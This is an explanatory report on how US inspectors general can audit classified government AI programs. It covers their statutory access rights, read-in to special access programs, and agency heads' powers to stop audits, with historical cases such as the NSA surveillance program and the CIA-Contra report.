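# Inspectors general as a check on classified AI programs

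## What is an inspector general, and what is a classified AI program?

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a US government agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports the findings to its head and to Congress. Nearly every large federal body has one, including those that work largely in secret, such as the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. A classified AI program is a secret government effort to build or use artificial intelligence. Officials withhold its details, and sometimes its existence, on national security grounds. Journalists, academics and independent testers can't get access to such a program, and most members of Congress know little about it. An IG's staff work inside the agency and can hold the necessary clearances, so the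 IG is one of the few people who can check on the program.

### What the office does

In *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), the Congressional Research Service counted 70 statutory IGs and sorted their work by scope. An audit examines whether a whole program or operation works, complies with the law, and has internal controls that catch mistakes. An inspection is usually narrower, covering one site or one aspect of a program, and its standards require less evidence and documentation than the federal standards for audits. An investigation examines possible misconduct by a particular employee, contractor or grant recipient, and can lead to a prosecution or a firing.

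The IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs has used audits, inspections, and investigations to examine how long veterans wait for care. The office audited waiting times across a regional network of medical centers, inspected access to care at one center, and investigated staff at one center for allegedly manipulating the figures. For AI, an audit might cover how a department tests its models before using them, while an investigation might concern one manager who doctored a test result.

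The U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General* requires the IG to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems in the agency's programs. In practice, much of this information goes to the agency head first. The IG writes a report every six months, and the head forwards it to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but may not change the report. The IG reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem to the head immediately, and the head then has seven days to send that report to Congress, also unaltered.

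The Intelligence Community inspector general, who sits in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, works under a different statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, this IG reports to the Director and to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The IG must tell the Director about problems and deficiencies generally, but must tell the committees only about "significant" ones. IGs under the main statute must post their audit reports online within three days, but the Congressional Research Service found no explicit duty of that kind for the IGs of the CIA and the Intelligence Community.

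An IG must "recommend corrective action" and then report on whether anyone is taking it, but cannot give orders. If an IG found that a secret laboratory had skipped its safety tests, the IG could not halt the next training run, dismiss the laboratory's director or freeze its budget. The agency head might do those things, and Congress could cut off the money, so the IG's influence depends on one of them caring enough to act.

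Congress chose this arrangement deliberately. When it was designing the modern office in the 1970s, a House committee wanted an official with "no program operating responsibilities", presumably because an IG who directed a program would later have to audit his or her own decisions. The drawback is that an agency head can take no action on a recommendation if nobody in Congress pushes for it.

Who appoints the IG also matters, because the power to remove generally goes with the power to appoint. The President nominates and the Senate confirms 35 of the 70, and agency heads appoint the other 35. The IGs of the Defense Department, the CIA, the Intelligence Community, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites) are Senate-confirmed, but the directors of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency appoint their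 own. Even a Senate-confirmed IG works under the "general supervision" of the agency head, who in defense and intelligence can sometimes stop a review on national security grounds.

### Where the statutes came from

Some agencies had internal auditors long before they had IGs, but those auditors often answered to the managers whose programs they audited. After congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, Congress gave that department an IG in 1976. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the model to 12 federal bodies. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted to remove what it called "the inherent conflict of interest" in the old arrangement. Congress added the Defense Department in 1982.

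The CIA held out longer, with an IG office it had created itself. The Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, showed how little that office could find out. The congressional committee that investigated the affair concluded that the CIA's IG had lacked "the manpower, resources, and tenacity" to uncover key facts. That finding came up again at a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing on a bill to create a stronger office. According to the CIA's own history of the office, another weakness was that inspectors, including the IG, often went back to work in the units they had just inspected.

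Congress created a statutory IG for the CIA in November 1989, over the opposition of William Webster, then the agency's director. In *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General*, Kaiser (1989) observed that the CIA had been the last major agency without one, and that the new IG had more autonomy than the old office but less than IGs under the 1978 Act.

An act of 7 October 2010 created the Intelligence Community inspector general, who covers everything within the Director of National Intelligence's responsibility. The Director's previous IG could look only at the Director's own office and had substantially less authority and independence. The Office of the Intelligence Community Inspector General described its task in *Who We Are* as finding risks and failings that cut across the intelligence agencies. As with the CIA's IG, Congress wrote a separate statute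 instead of amending the 1978 Act. An IG's powers over a secret AI program therefore depend a good deal on which agency houses it.

### Levels, compartments and special access programs

The government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage its disclosure would do. Reading a classified document requires a clearance at the right level, but the clearance alone isn't enough. Agencies also divide the information within a level into compartments, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022). A compartment is a body of classified information open only to people approved for it by name. Signals intelligence and intelligence from human sources are in separate compartments, and a general with a Top Secret clearance can't see either without approval.

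A program that works this way is a compartmented program. The Defense Department's main legal form is the special access program. Executive Order 13526, the presidential order that governs classification, defines this as a program with safeguards and access requirements beyond those normal for information at the same level. The intelligence agencies have their own version, the controlled access program, and manage it separately. The Defense Department's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) reserves special access programs for cases where the threat to particular information is "exceptional" and ordinary classified handling would not be enough, or where a statute requires one.

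Outsiders may know that an acknowledged program exists but not what is in it, while the existence of an unacknowledged program is itself secret. Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket for missile defense, was once unacknowledged. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) recalled that it led to an IG audit, as did the A-12, a naval aircraft project that the Department abandoned after it had become a multibillion-dollar failure.

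The most secret special access programs are called waived programs. Normally, the Secretary of Defense reports on special access programs to the defense committees of Congress, and a new program can't start until 30 days after the committees receive notice. But under the U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, the Secretary can leave information out of the reports if including it would harm national security. The Secretary then gives that information only to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, a total of eight of the 535 members of Congress.

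The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) also allows access for the staff director and one security manager of each of those committees. The intelligence committees get the same narrow access to programs within their jurisdiction. Anyone else in Congress needs approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, has a parallel statute in the U.S. Code with a similar waiver.

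Read-in is the formal step that admits a cleared person to a compartmented program. For a special access program, someone already in the program must nominate the candidate and justify the candidate's need to know. The candidate must hold a current clearance, have an acceptable background investigation or be under continuous vetting, accept that they may be given a random polygraph test, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. An official with authority over access then approves or refuses the nomination. For the more tightly held programs, that official can be the program manager.

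An auditor must know that a program exists before requesting access to it, and the person who controls access may be the one whose work the auditor wants to examine. Congress has tried to address this by giving IGs their own access rights.

### What would make an AI program secret

Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also concern a subject the order lists, such as military plans, intelligence activities, or scientific or technological matters related to national security. The order normally doesn't cover a model that a company trained with its own money on public data, however capable the model is. But AI work can meet the order's conditions in several ways.

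The most obvious way for an AI program to become classified is through its data. If engineers train a model on intercepted messages, the model may later reproduce some of them, so its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are all that anyone needs to copy it) would probably need the same protection as the intercepts. A program can also be classified because of how the model is used. If a department used an ordinary commercial model to pick targets or break into foreign networks, the model itself would not be secret, but its instructions, its answers and the fact that the department was using it this way could all be classified. The government might also pay to have a new model built and classify the weights to keep them from a rival.

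Evaluation results, the records of tests of what a model can do and where it fails, may also be classified. A finding that a model can discover unknown flaws in military software, or that a certain phrasing makes it ignore its instructions, would be useful to an adversary and is an obvious thing to classify. Somebody checking the program's safety would want to read the same finding. Finally, the Department could decline to acknowledge the program at all. These choices need not be consistent, and an auditor could plausibly be read in to the compartment that holds the training data but not the one that holds the test results.

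Private companies join such programs by contract. The Department attaches a security form, the DD Form 254, which describes the classified work, and the company's people can then get access to the special access information their contract covers. For an unacknowledged program, the form itself is classified. A company's own safety team might therefore not know what their colleagues are building unless the contract also covers the team.

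Outside inspection of these arrangements is also shrinking. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which checks how contractors protect classified information, is due to stop doing so for special access contracts by July 2029. Each part of the Department that manages such programs will designate another security office to take over. The change may well make the security checks more expert, but it also puts the choice of inspector closer to the people who run the program.

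### A national AGI project

A national AGI project is a proposed government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Proposals differ on whether a federal agency would build AGI itself or direct private companies to build it.

A classified AI program could easily end up with classified weights, classified test results, a large contractor workforce and very few people in Congress who knew the details. Whether an inspector general (IG) could act as a check on it depends on access, independence and speed. The IG's staff would have to be granted access to the program, see its records and question the people involved, including contractors. They would have to be able to finish and report a review without the agency head stopping the work or the President removing the IG because of it. And they would have to report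 their findings in time for someone to act on them. This is harder in AI than in aircraft procurement, because a developer may train and deploy a new model in less time than a large audit takes.

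## What can inspectors general see inside compartmented programs?

The law gives inspectors general (IGs) a broad right to see what their agencies do, with no general exception for compartmented programs. That right is harder to use on a secret AI program, because several IGs may have a claim to the review and each auditor must be read in to the program.

### What the statutes allow

The Intelligence Community IG's access rights are in section 3033 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, and the CIA IG's are in section 3517 of the same title. The Defense IG relies on section 406 of title 5, subject to limits in section 408.

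| | Intelligence Community IG | CIA IG | Defense IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Direct access to all materials on programs within the Director of National Intelligence's responsibility | Direct access to all materials on CIA programs | Timely access to all materials the Department has on its programs |
| Employees and contractors' staff | Anyone at any intelligence agency or its contractors whom the IG needs | Anyone at the CIA or its contractors whose testimony the IG needs | No comparable clause |
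| Agency head | Direct and prompt access | Direct and prompt access | Direct and prompt access |
| Classification | Not enough by itself to justify refusal | No clause | No clause, but Department policy grants access regardless of classification |
| Failure to cooperate | The Director must take administrative action, which can include dismissal or ending a contract | Grounds for the same penalties | The IG reports the refusal to the Secretary |

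Only the Intelligence Community statute explicitly addresses compartments. Under it, the level of "classification or compartmentation" is not "in and of itself" a sufficient reason to keep material from the IG. A program manager therefore can't refuse an auditor a file just because it is compartmented, but might still give another reason, such as the auditor's lack of a need to know. The rule covers only materials, not interviews. The CIA statute has no such clause, but it gives the CIA's IG a right to "all records" with no exception for compartmented ones.

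For the Defense IG, section 406 overrides other laws unless Congress has passed one that expressly limits an IG's access. Section 408 is such a limit. It lets the Secretary of Defense stop a review that needs information about intelligence, operational plans or other sensitive matters. The Department of Defense's *DoD Office of Inspector General Access to Records and Information* (2024) directs everyone below the Secretary to cooperate. Officials, service members and contractors may refuse only on the grounds in those two sections, and only the Secretary can withhold information under section 408.

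Disputes can take six weeks to reach the Secretary. A part of the Department that objects to a request has 15 working days to write to the IG, who then has another 15 to forward the objection. The instruction sets no deadline for the Secretary's answer. Six weeks is not long in a procurement audit, but the staff of an AI program might start using a new model in that time.

If the Intelligence Community or CIA IG has exhausted every alternative and still can't get significant documents, the IG must immediately report this to the intelligence committees. Both IGs also address access in their semiannual reports. The Intelligence Community IG certifies "whether or not" the office has had full and direct access, while the CIA statute requires a certification "that" it has, wording that seems to presume full access.

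Inspectors general have weaker access to information held by other agencies than to their own agency's. The Intelligence Community IG needs the Director's agreement before asking another part of the government for help. The CIA's IG had the same restriction until Congress removed it in 2010. The other agency has to help either IG only as far as is practicable and allowed by its own rules. These limits could matter if an intelligence agency trained a model on another department's computers.

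Training logs, test results and probably a model's weights would count as "records" or "other materials". But none of the statutes mentions a right to run the system. An IG who could read a test report but not query the model would be relying on the people who wrote the report. The Intelligence Community IG may hire outside experts if it has the money, but they would also need to be read in to the program.

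### Which inspector general has jurisdiction

The CIA's IG covers the CIA. The Defense IG covers the whole Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Reconnaissance Office, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, each of which also has its own IG. The Intelligence Community IG covers work at all of these agencies. If the NSA trained a model and CIA analysts used it, the NSA, CIA, Defense and Intelligence Community IGs could all plausibly claim the review.

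The U.S. Code requires IGs whose work overlaps with the Intelligence Community IG's to settle quickly who will do it. They can ask for help from the Intelligence Community Inspectors General Forum, which includes every IG who oversees an intelligence agency. The Intelligence Community IG chairs the Forum, but the Forum has no authority over its members. If it can't settle a dispute between the Intelligence Community IG and a department's IG, the question goes to the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the department. These are the officials whose programs the IGs want to review, and the statute has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two officials.

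The IG who does the review must send the results to the other IGs with jurisdiction. The Forum is also meant to keep its members informed of one another's work. Compartmented programs make this harder, because an IG who has been read in can't freely discuss the program with a colleague who hasn't.

The Intelligence Community IG can also enter an agency to do a review, after giving the agency's head reasonable notice and coordinating with the agency's own IG. The right of entry covers "any place occupied by" the agency. It is not obvious whether that includes a company's data center running the agency's model.

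A special access program for AI-controlled aircraft, for example, may have nothing to do with intelligence, in which case it would fall to the Defense IG. That office has experience with special access programs. Its archived 2013 web page, *Intelligence and Special Program Assessments*, described a unit that covered intelligence, nuclear and special access programs, and listed "critical work on several Special Access Projects" among the unit's recent work.

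In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general (IG) evaluated whether the Department's inspections of special access contractors were protecting their facilities, information and technology. At first the public learned only the report's title. The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, requested a copy, and its *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program* has the nine-page redacted version that the Department released four months later. The Defense IG does therefore gain access to special access programs, although outsiders can seldom judge how much it finds.

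### How an auditor gets in

The Defense Department has published details of its read-in procedure for special access programs, and the procedure also applies to the IG's staff. Auditors therefore have a right to records "regardless of classification" only if they hold the necessary clearances and have been admitted to the program.

An auditor first fills in a program access request, DD Form 2835. The IG's office sends it to the Special Access Program Central Office, which maintains the Department's single record of who has access to which programs. The head of the Central Office reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

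The auditor also needs the usual nomination from someone already in the program. The Department of Defense accepts a contribution to "program execution or oversight" as a reason to grant access, which should cover an audit, but it limits access to the minimum number of people necessary. An earlier instruction (Department of Defense, 2013) treated eligible employees with audit or statutory oversight duties as having a need to know, although an approving official still decided how much access they required. The policy section of the 2024 replacement has no such presumption.

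Who approves the request depends on the kind of program. The Department of Defense distinguishes Joint Force Integration programs, which are meant for wide use across the armed forces, from Strategic Enabler programs, which are more closely held. Fairly low-level officials can approve requests for Joint Force Integration programs. For Strategic Enabler programs, the head of the military service or agency holds the authority and can delegate it no further than the special access staff or the program manager. A secret effort to build a highly capable model would very likely be a Strategic Enabler program.

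Access to a program normally includes access to everything beneath it, so an auditor admitted near the top can see more, but the head of the Central Office can make exceptions. The Central Office also runs a process that gives people such as contract auditors only the information their task requires, without a detailed briefing. This makes it easier to admit them, but they may not know what has been left out.

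Department of Defense policies don't fix how many of an IG's staff can have access to a program. The Department's *Special Access Program (SAP) Policy* (2010), since replaced, gives some idea of how few people may be allowed in. It generally gave access to one majority and one minority staff member from each congressional committee per program, and fewer for waived programs. An audit of an AI program would need at least an auditor, a supervisor, a lawyer and someone who knows how to test a model. With access for only two people, the IG might have to leave out the technical expert.

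### When nobody tells the office

Neither the Intelligence Community statute nor the CIA statute requires an agency to tell its IG when it opens a new compartment, so an IG can honestly certify full access to everything relevant without knowing that a program exists.

The Defense IG is also not listed as a member of the committee that governs special access programs, so the IG can't count on learning of a new program by sitting in on its approval. The Deputy Secretary chairs the committee, and its members include under secretaries, the vice chiefs of the armed services, the general counsel and the chief information officer.

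The Central Office knows which programs exist, so the most direct remedy would be for the Defense IG to request a complete list before deciding what to audit. Under the 2010 policy, the Deputy Secretary approved a list each year of posts whose holders had access to all special access programs. Adding the IG's post to such a list would solve most of the problem, at least for programs that go through the Central Office.

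An IG might also learn of a program from Congress. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires the Director of National Intelligence to brief certain committees and congressional leaders at least twice a year on every controlled access program. A committee uneasy about a program could ask the IG to look into it. Otherwise, the IG depends on an insider's complaint, an unusual budget item, or a reference in another audit to learn that the program exists.

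Knowing about a program doesn't guarantee a read-in, as the Department of Homeland Security's refusals to its own IG have shown.

### The Defense Department's other overseer

The Defense Department also has a Senior Intelligence Oversight Official, who checks whether its intelligence work is lawful and proper but is not an IG. In April 2017, the Department's Directive 5148.13 gave this official "complete and unrestricted access" to information about its intelligence activities, including those in special access programs. It also required the heads of intelligence organizations to give internal overseers access to any employee. The Federation of American Scientists' commentary *DoD* (2017) welcomed the principle but observed that outsiders couldn't tell how well internal oversight was working.

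Nothing had replaced the directive by August 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Directives* still listed the 2017 version, with no changes, and one of the department's web pages still described it as the basis of the oversight program. But Congress had given the official's post its own statute in December 2024 and told the Secretary to review the directive and update it as appropriate, according to Counsel Stack's *Senior intelligence oversight official*.

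The statute might be narrower than the directive. It gives the official the information needed for the job, but the Secretary decides what that is, according to PolicyRisk's summary. It also guarantees direct access to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. The Secretary or a designee chooses the official, and in October 2025 the Secretary moved the official's office under the Department's Director of Administration and Management, according to the Department of War's history of the program. The official could be a useful source for an IG but could hardly replace one.

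### The warrantless surveillance program

On 4 October 2001, about three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect certain communications without court warrants, including some phone calls and emails between the United States and other countries. He renewed the authorization roughly every 45 days. Officials later called this the President's Surveillance Program. It ran until early 2007, when orders from the foreign intelligence court replaced it.

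IGs wrote two main accounts of the President's Surveillance Program. In July 2009, the IGs of the Defense Department, the Justice Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published an unclassified joint report. The NSA IG's office had written a longer classified draft that March, which Edward Snowden leaked and the *Guardian* published in 2013.

According to the draft, the White House tightly controlled who could know about the program. Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, could give the agency's operational staff access, but he needed White House approval to include its IG. Joel Brenner, who had become IG in April 2002, gained access that August, ten months after the program began.

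The people involved gave different reasons for the delay. The NSA's general counsel said the President would not allow it sooner. Hayden, the agency's director, didn't remember exactly, but thought admitting the IG would have been inappropriate while nobody knew how long the program would last. Brenner suggested that the White House or the NSA's leaders might not have wanted to admit an acting IG or a new one. Hayden eventually argued for admitting the IG, so he seems to have wanted this before the White House did.

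The read-in allowed the IG's office to learn in early 2003 that the NSA had not reported some violations of the President's authorization to the usual overseers, because none of them had the clearance to read the report. But Brenner still couldn't see the Justice Department opinion that served as the program's legal basis. Barton Gellman recounts in *Angler* (2008) that when Brenner and the NSA's acting general counsel asked to see it in December 2003, David Addington, the Vice President's counsel, refused. The IG could check whether the NSA was following the President's authorization, but not the legal reasoning behind it.

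The Justice Department's IG, Glenn Fine, was admitted much later. Until mid-2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI knew about the program, and the joint report criticized the reliance on one of them, John Yoo, for the initial legal analysis. Lawyers who joined the program later found serious flaws in Yoo's work. In March 2004, senior officials were ready to resign over the program, and the President agreed to change parts of it. The IG still had no access. The White House agreed to clear his investigators only in November 2006, almost a year after the *New York Times* had revealed the program.

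The law has improved in some ways since 2002, when the NSA's IG was appointed by the agency's director and had no statutory powers, and the Intelligence Community IG did not exist. An IG today could cite the rule that compartmentation alone doesn't justify refusing access. But that rule helps most when an agency is withholding records. It would help less if the White House kept the access list for a national AGI project and the agency's director had to ask permission to add the IG.

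Congress ordered the joint review in July 2008, which brought in the IGs of the Defense Department, the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence. They and their colleagues interviewed about 200 people, but Yoo, Addington and three other central figures declined, and the IGs had no power to compel testimony from former officials. The joint report came out more than two years after the program ended.

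## When can an agency head stop an audit?

Most agency heads can't stop an audit. The Inspector General Act generally forbids them to prevent an inspector general (IG) from starting, carrying out or completing one, or from issuing a subpoena during one. But Congress has made exceptions for most of the agencies likely to run a secret AI program. These exceptions give the agency head a prohibition power, which is the statutory authority to stop an IG's audit, investigation or subpoena on national security grounds.

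The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) identified seven bodies whose leaders could stop an inspector general's audit: the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security and the Treasury, the CIA, the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve. Congress has since given a similar power to the Director of National Intelligence and a narrower one to the Secretary of Energy.

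### How the powers compare

The U.S. Code gives the Defense Secretary the power to stop an audit in *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, and gives the Homeland Security Secretary that power in *Special provisions concerning the Department of Homeland Security*. The other four agency heads in the table have their own sections of the code.

| Official | Subjects covered | Test: stopping the work must be necessary to... | Subpoenas | Access to information | Notices |
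|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | Any | Protect "vital national security interests" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Director sends reasons to the intelligence committees within 7 days and informs the IG at the same time |
| CIA Director | Any | Protect "vital national security interests" | Yes | Not mentioned | Same as above |
| Secretary of Defense | Sensitive operational plans; intelligence and counterintelligence; other Defense units' national security criminal investigations; other serious threats to national security | Preserve "national security interests" | Yes | Yes | IG informs Congress within 30 days; Secretary sends Congress reasons within 30 days after that |
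| Secretary of Homeland Security | Intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism; criminal investigations; undercover work; confidential sources; Secret Service protection; other serious threats to national security | Prevent disclosure of the listed information, preserve national security, or prevent "significant impairment" to US interests | Yes | Yes | Secretary gives the IG written reasons within 7 days; IG sends them to Congress with a response within 30 days of receipt |
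| Secretary of the Treasury | Criminal investigations; undercover work; confidential sources; policy deliberations that could move markets; intelligence and counterintelligence; Secret Service protection; other serious threats to national security | Prevent disclosure of the listed information or "significant impairment" to national interests | Yes | Yes | Secretary gives the IG written reasons, with no deadline; IG sends a copy to Congress within 30 days of receipt |
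| Attorney General | Civil and criminal investigations; undercover work; confidential sources; intelligence and counterintelligence; other serious threats to national security | Same as the Treasury | Yes | Yes | Same as the Treasury |

Limiting agency heads to listed subjects would rarely protect an audit of a compartmented AI program, because each list includes intelligence matters and a catch-all for anything whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Defense Secretary could nearly always cite the catch-all to stop an audit of a special access program. An audit that needed no sensitive information, such as one of whether a contractor had overcharged for electricity, would be harder to stop.

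"Vital national security interests" is the strictest test as written, but the statutes don't define "vital", and the agency head alone decides whether the facts meet the test. The tests for Justice, the Treasury and Homeland Security are looser, because their heads can stop an audit just to prevent the disclosure of listed information. It isn't clear whether that means disclosure to the public or to the IG's own cleared staff. If it means disclosure to the staff, almost any audit of a secret program would qualify.

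The four department heads in the table also have "authority, direction, and control" over IG work that needs the listed information. A Secretary could therefore probably narrow or postpone an audit instead of forbidding it, and would have to give the same notices. The two intelligence directors have only "general supervision" of their IGs.

The U.S. Code lets the Director of National Intelligence forbid an audit, but the provision doesn't mention access to records. An inspector general could argue that the office keeps its ordinary right to read the program's files despite such an order. The Director would presumably reply that reading them amounts to a "review", which the order can also forbid.

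Under the U.S. Code, the Defense Secretary can also stop audits by the separate IGs of four intelligence agencies within the Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), or block those IGs' access to information. The Secretary must first consult the Director of National Intelligence and determine that the step is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The Secretary then has seven days to give reasons to the armed services and intelligence committees.

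The Energy Secretary can't order an audit to stop, but can withhold some of the information it needs. A provision that Congress added to the U.S. Code in December 2016 lets the Secretary deny the Energy IG access to intelligence, nuclear safeguards information and Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. The Secretary must give the IG written reasons within seven days, and the IG then has 30 days to report to Congress. This could matter for AI because the Energy Department's laboratories have some of the government's largest supercomputers. If a laboratory trained a model on weapons designs, the IG could still audit the project, but perhaps without seeing the training data, the test results or the weights.

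### Before or after the inspector general decides

The powers also differ in when an agency head can use them. The Attorney General and the Secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security can stop an IG from "carrying out or completing" work, but their provisions don't list starting it. The Defense Secretary and the CIA Director can also stop an IG from starting work. All five must wait until the IG has decided to act.

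The Director of National Intelligence could plausibly read the statute as allowing a standing order that puts a compartment off limits before the IG has planned any audit of it. The Director would still have to notify the intelligence committees and the IG of the order. If the IG had never heard of the compartment, the notice might be the first hint that it existed, so a Director who wanted to hide a program would do better to issue no order.

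The difference in timing may be slight, since an Attorney General could stop an audit the day it opened. But an IG who has decided on an audit has usually worked out what to examine and why, and can explain to Congress what the order prevented. An IG facing a standing order may know too little about the program to say whether the order is reasonable.

### A prohibited audit, day by day

Suppose an intelligence agency is training a large model inside a classified compartment. The Intelligence Community IG opens an audit to check whether the developers are testing the model for dangerous abilities, and the Director of National Intelligence prohibits the audit on day 0. The auditors stop work, and the training continues.

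Within seven days of stopping an audit, the Director must send the House and Senate intelligence committees an appropriately classified statement of reasons. The Director must tell the IG when sending it and provide a copy, but can leave out anything that would reveal intelligence sources and methods. The IG can then send the committees comments, although an IG with a heavily redacted copy may not know exactly what to rebut.

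The IG doesn't have to wait for the Director's statement. The statute separately requires the IG to report immediately to the committees if the IG and the Director can't resolve a difference that affects the IG's duties. An IG willing to use that provision could write to the committees on day 1. The CIA's IG has the same duty, and a prohibition there follows the same timetable.

Now suppose the model belongs to a Defense Department special access program, and the Secretary prohibits an audit by the Defense IG. The IG has until day 30 to send a statement about the prohibition to the armed services committees and other appropriate committees. The Secretary does not have to report to Congress until the IG sends that statement, and then has 30 days to send reasons. Congress may therefore not receive the reasons until day 60, but if the IG sends the statement on day 1, they are due by day 31.

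Congress would learn of the prohibition later than it would under the intelligence statute, and perhaps no more members would learn of it. If the program were waived, the IG would have to either explain the prohibition to a full committee without revealing what the program was or deal only with the few members entitled to know about it.

In either case, the committees would know that the IG had wanted to examine the training run, and they would have the agency head's reasons and possibly the IG's objections. They would not know whether the developers had tested the model properly, because nobody would have finished checking. If the agency head stopped the audit on its first day, the committees would know little about the audit beyond its title and purpose.

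The committees can't overrule the order. None of these provisions gives a prohibition an expiry date, requires the agency head to renew it, or sets up an appeal. The committees could question the agency head and the IG in a closed hearing or demand the program's records. The Homeland Security statute expressly preserves Congress's own access to information, and the other prohibition provisions don't take it away. Congress could also cut the program's funding or pass a law ordering the audit, but either would need a majority in both houses and usually the President's signature. A training run that takes a few months could easily be over before Congress acted.

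Overlapping jurisdiction gives the IGs some protection. If the NSA were training the model, the Defense Secretary could stop both the NSA and Defense IGs, but would have to act under two statutes, each with its own set of notices. Only the Director of National Intelligence could stop the Intelligence Community IG. The overlap helps only if a second IG is willing to take up an audit that an agency head has just forbidden to the first. The Secretary and the Director may also well act together, since both answer to the President.

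### How often agency heads have used the power

When GAO contacted the IG offices at the seven agencies in 2009, only the Justice Department's office reported that its agency head had ever used the power, in one case. By then the Defense Secretary had held the power for 27 years and the CIA Director for almost 20, and both periods included the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

The Justice Department case began with a 1996 series in the *San Jose Mercury News*. The series alleged that US officials had ignored or protected cocaine dealers linked to the Contras, the Nicaraguan rebels in the Iran-Contra affair. Michael Bromwich, the Justice Department's IG, investigated for 15 months. On 17 December 1997 he signed a 407-page report and planned to publish it the next day.

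Bromwich described what happened next in an epilogue to the DOJ Office of Inspector General's *The CIA-Contra-Crack Cocaine Controversy* (1998). Oscar Danilo Blandon, one of the main figures in the newspaper series, was a trafficker who had become an informant for the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA stopped using him after the series drew attention to him, but took him back in September 1997 for an investigation of international drug dealers. He had told those dealers that he had informed on only one person, but the IG's report showed that he had informed on many.

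Bromwich sent a draft to the DEA and federal prosecutors in November. On 8 December he learned that they objected to publication, arguing that it would endanger Blandon and the investigation. Bromwich answered that much of Blandon's cooperation was already on the public record and that withholding the report would feed suspicions of a cover-up. On 23 January 1998, Attorney General Janet Reno formally ordered him to defer publication, and he notified Congress the same day.

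Reno lifted the order on 14 July 1998, after the drug investigation had ended, and Bromwich published the report unchanged about a week later. In *Statement of Attorney General Reno* (1998), Reno explained that the delay had protected an undercover agent, an informant and the informant's family. Bromwich complained that the DEA had taken Blandon back without adequate notice to his office, but called the speculation about suppressed findings "groundless".

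Reno used the power about as well as one could hope. She had a specific reason, the order ended when that reason no longer applied, and Congress learned of the order at once. The case also shows that an Attorney General can treat the power to stop an IG from "completing" an investigation as covering the publication of a signed report. Reno said in her statement that she had decided in December, but the formal letter came five weeks after the planned publication date, so the Department seems to have held the report back for a while without a written order.

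The case is less reassuring as a precedent for AI programs. Bromwich had finished his work, so the order only delayed the report's release by about seven months. If an agency head stops an audit of a training run at the start, there is no report to release later. The IG could start again once the order ended, but by then the developers might have moved on to another model.

GAO's count came too early to include the Director of National Intelligence, and there seems to be no comparable public count for the years since 2009. A Director's statement of reasons can be classified and goes only to the intelligence committees. The U.S. Code requires the Intelligence Community IG's semiannual report to list the reviews "conducted" in the period, which might not include one the Director stopped before it began. The Defense statute requires notices to Congress but not to the public. A Defense Secretary,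 a CIA Director or a Director of National Intelligence could have used the power several times without outsiders knowing. The committees could publish a bare count with little risk to any program, much as GAO did.

The record for Homeland Security is clearer. Senator Tammy Duckworth wrote in February 2026 that no Homeland Security Secretary had ever invoked the power. In March, the Department's IG office confirmed in a letter that Secretary Kristi Noem had not invoked it in their current dispute over access to records (DHS OIG, 2026).

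### The case for and against

The main argument for letting an agency head stop an audit is that the audit itself can do damage. Auditors copy files, interview people and write reports, and each new person who learns a source's name or the target of a live operation might leak it. When Congress was considering a statutory IG for the CIA, the head of GAO discussed a proposed version of this power in *Statement of Charles Bowsher, Comptroller General Before the Select Committee on Intelligence*. That version referred to "ongoing operations", but the law Congress passed does not, so a CIA Director can stop an audit of an operation that ended years ago if vital interests require it.

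In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced the President's control over access to national security information to the Constitution itself. If Congress repealed every prohibition power, a President might therefore still claim a constitutional right to keep an IG out of a program, and would then owe no notice to anyone. On this view, the statutes are a reasonable compromise, because the executive branch gets a power it would probably claim anyway and Congress learns when an agency head uses it.

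CIA's *Briefing Book for the DDCI* includes an older argument for the director's control over the IG. Lawrence Houston, for many years the agency's general counsel, held that an IG who reported to anyone else would lose "absolute candor" with the director and the ability to keep files confidential. Congress largely rejected this view in 1989, when it required the CIA's IG to keep the intelligence committees informed. The director's power to prohibit an audit is roughly what remains of that control.

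Agency heads can use this power to protect themselves. The official who approved a secret training run, and perhaps promised the President a result by a certain date, also decides whether an audit of it would harm national security. Duckworth described the Homeland Security version of the power as offering a "broad range of pretextual options". Even an honest agency head could wrongly stop an audit by confusing embarrassment to the program with harm to the country.

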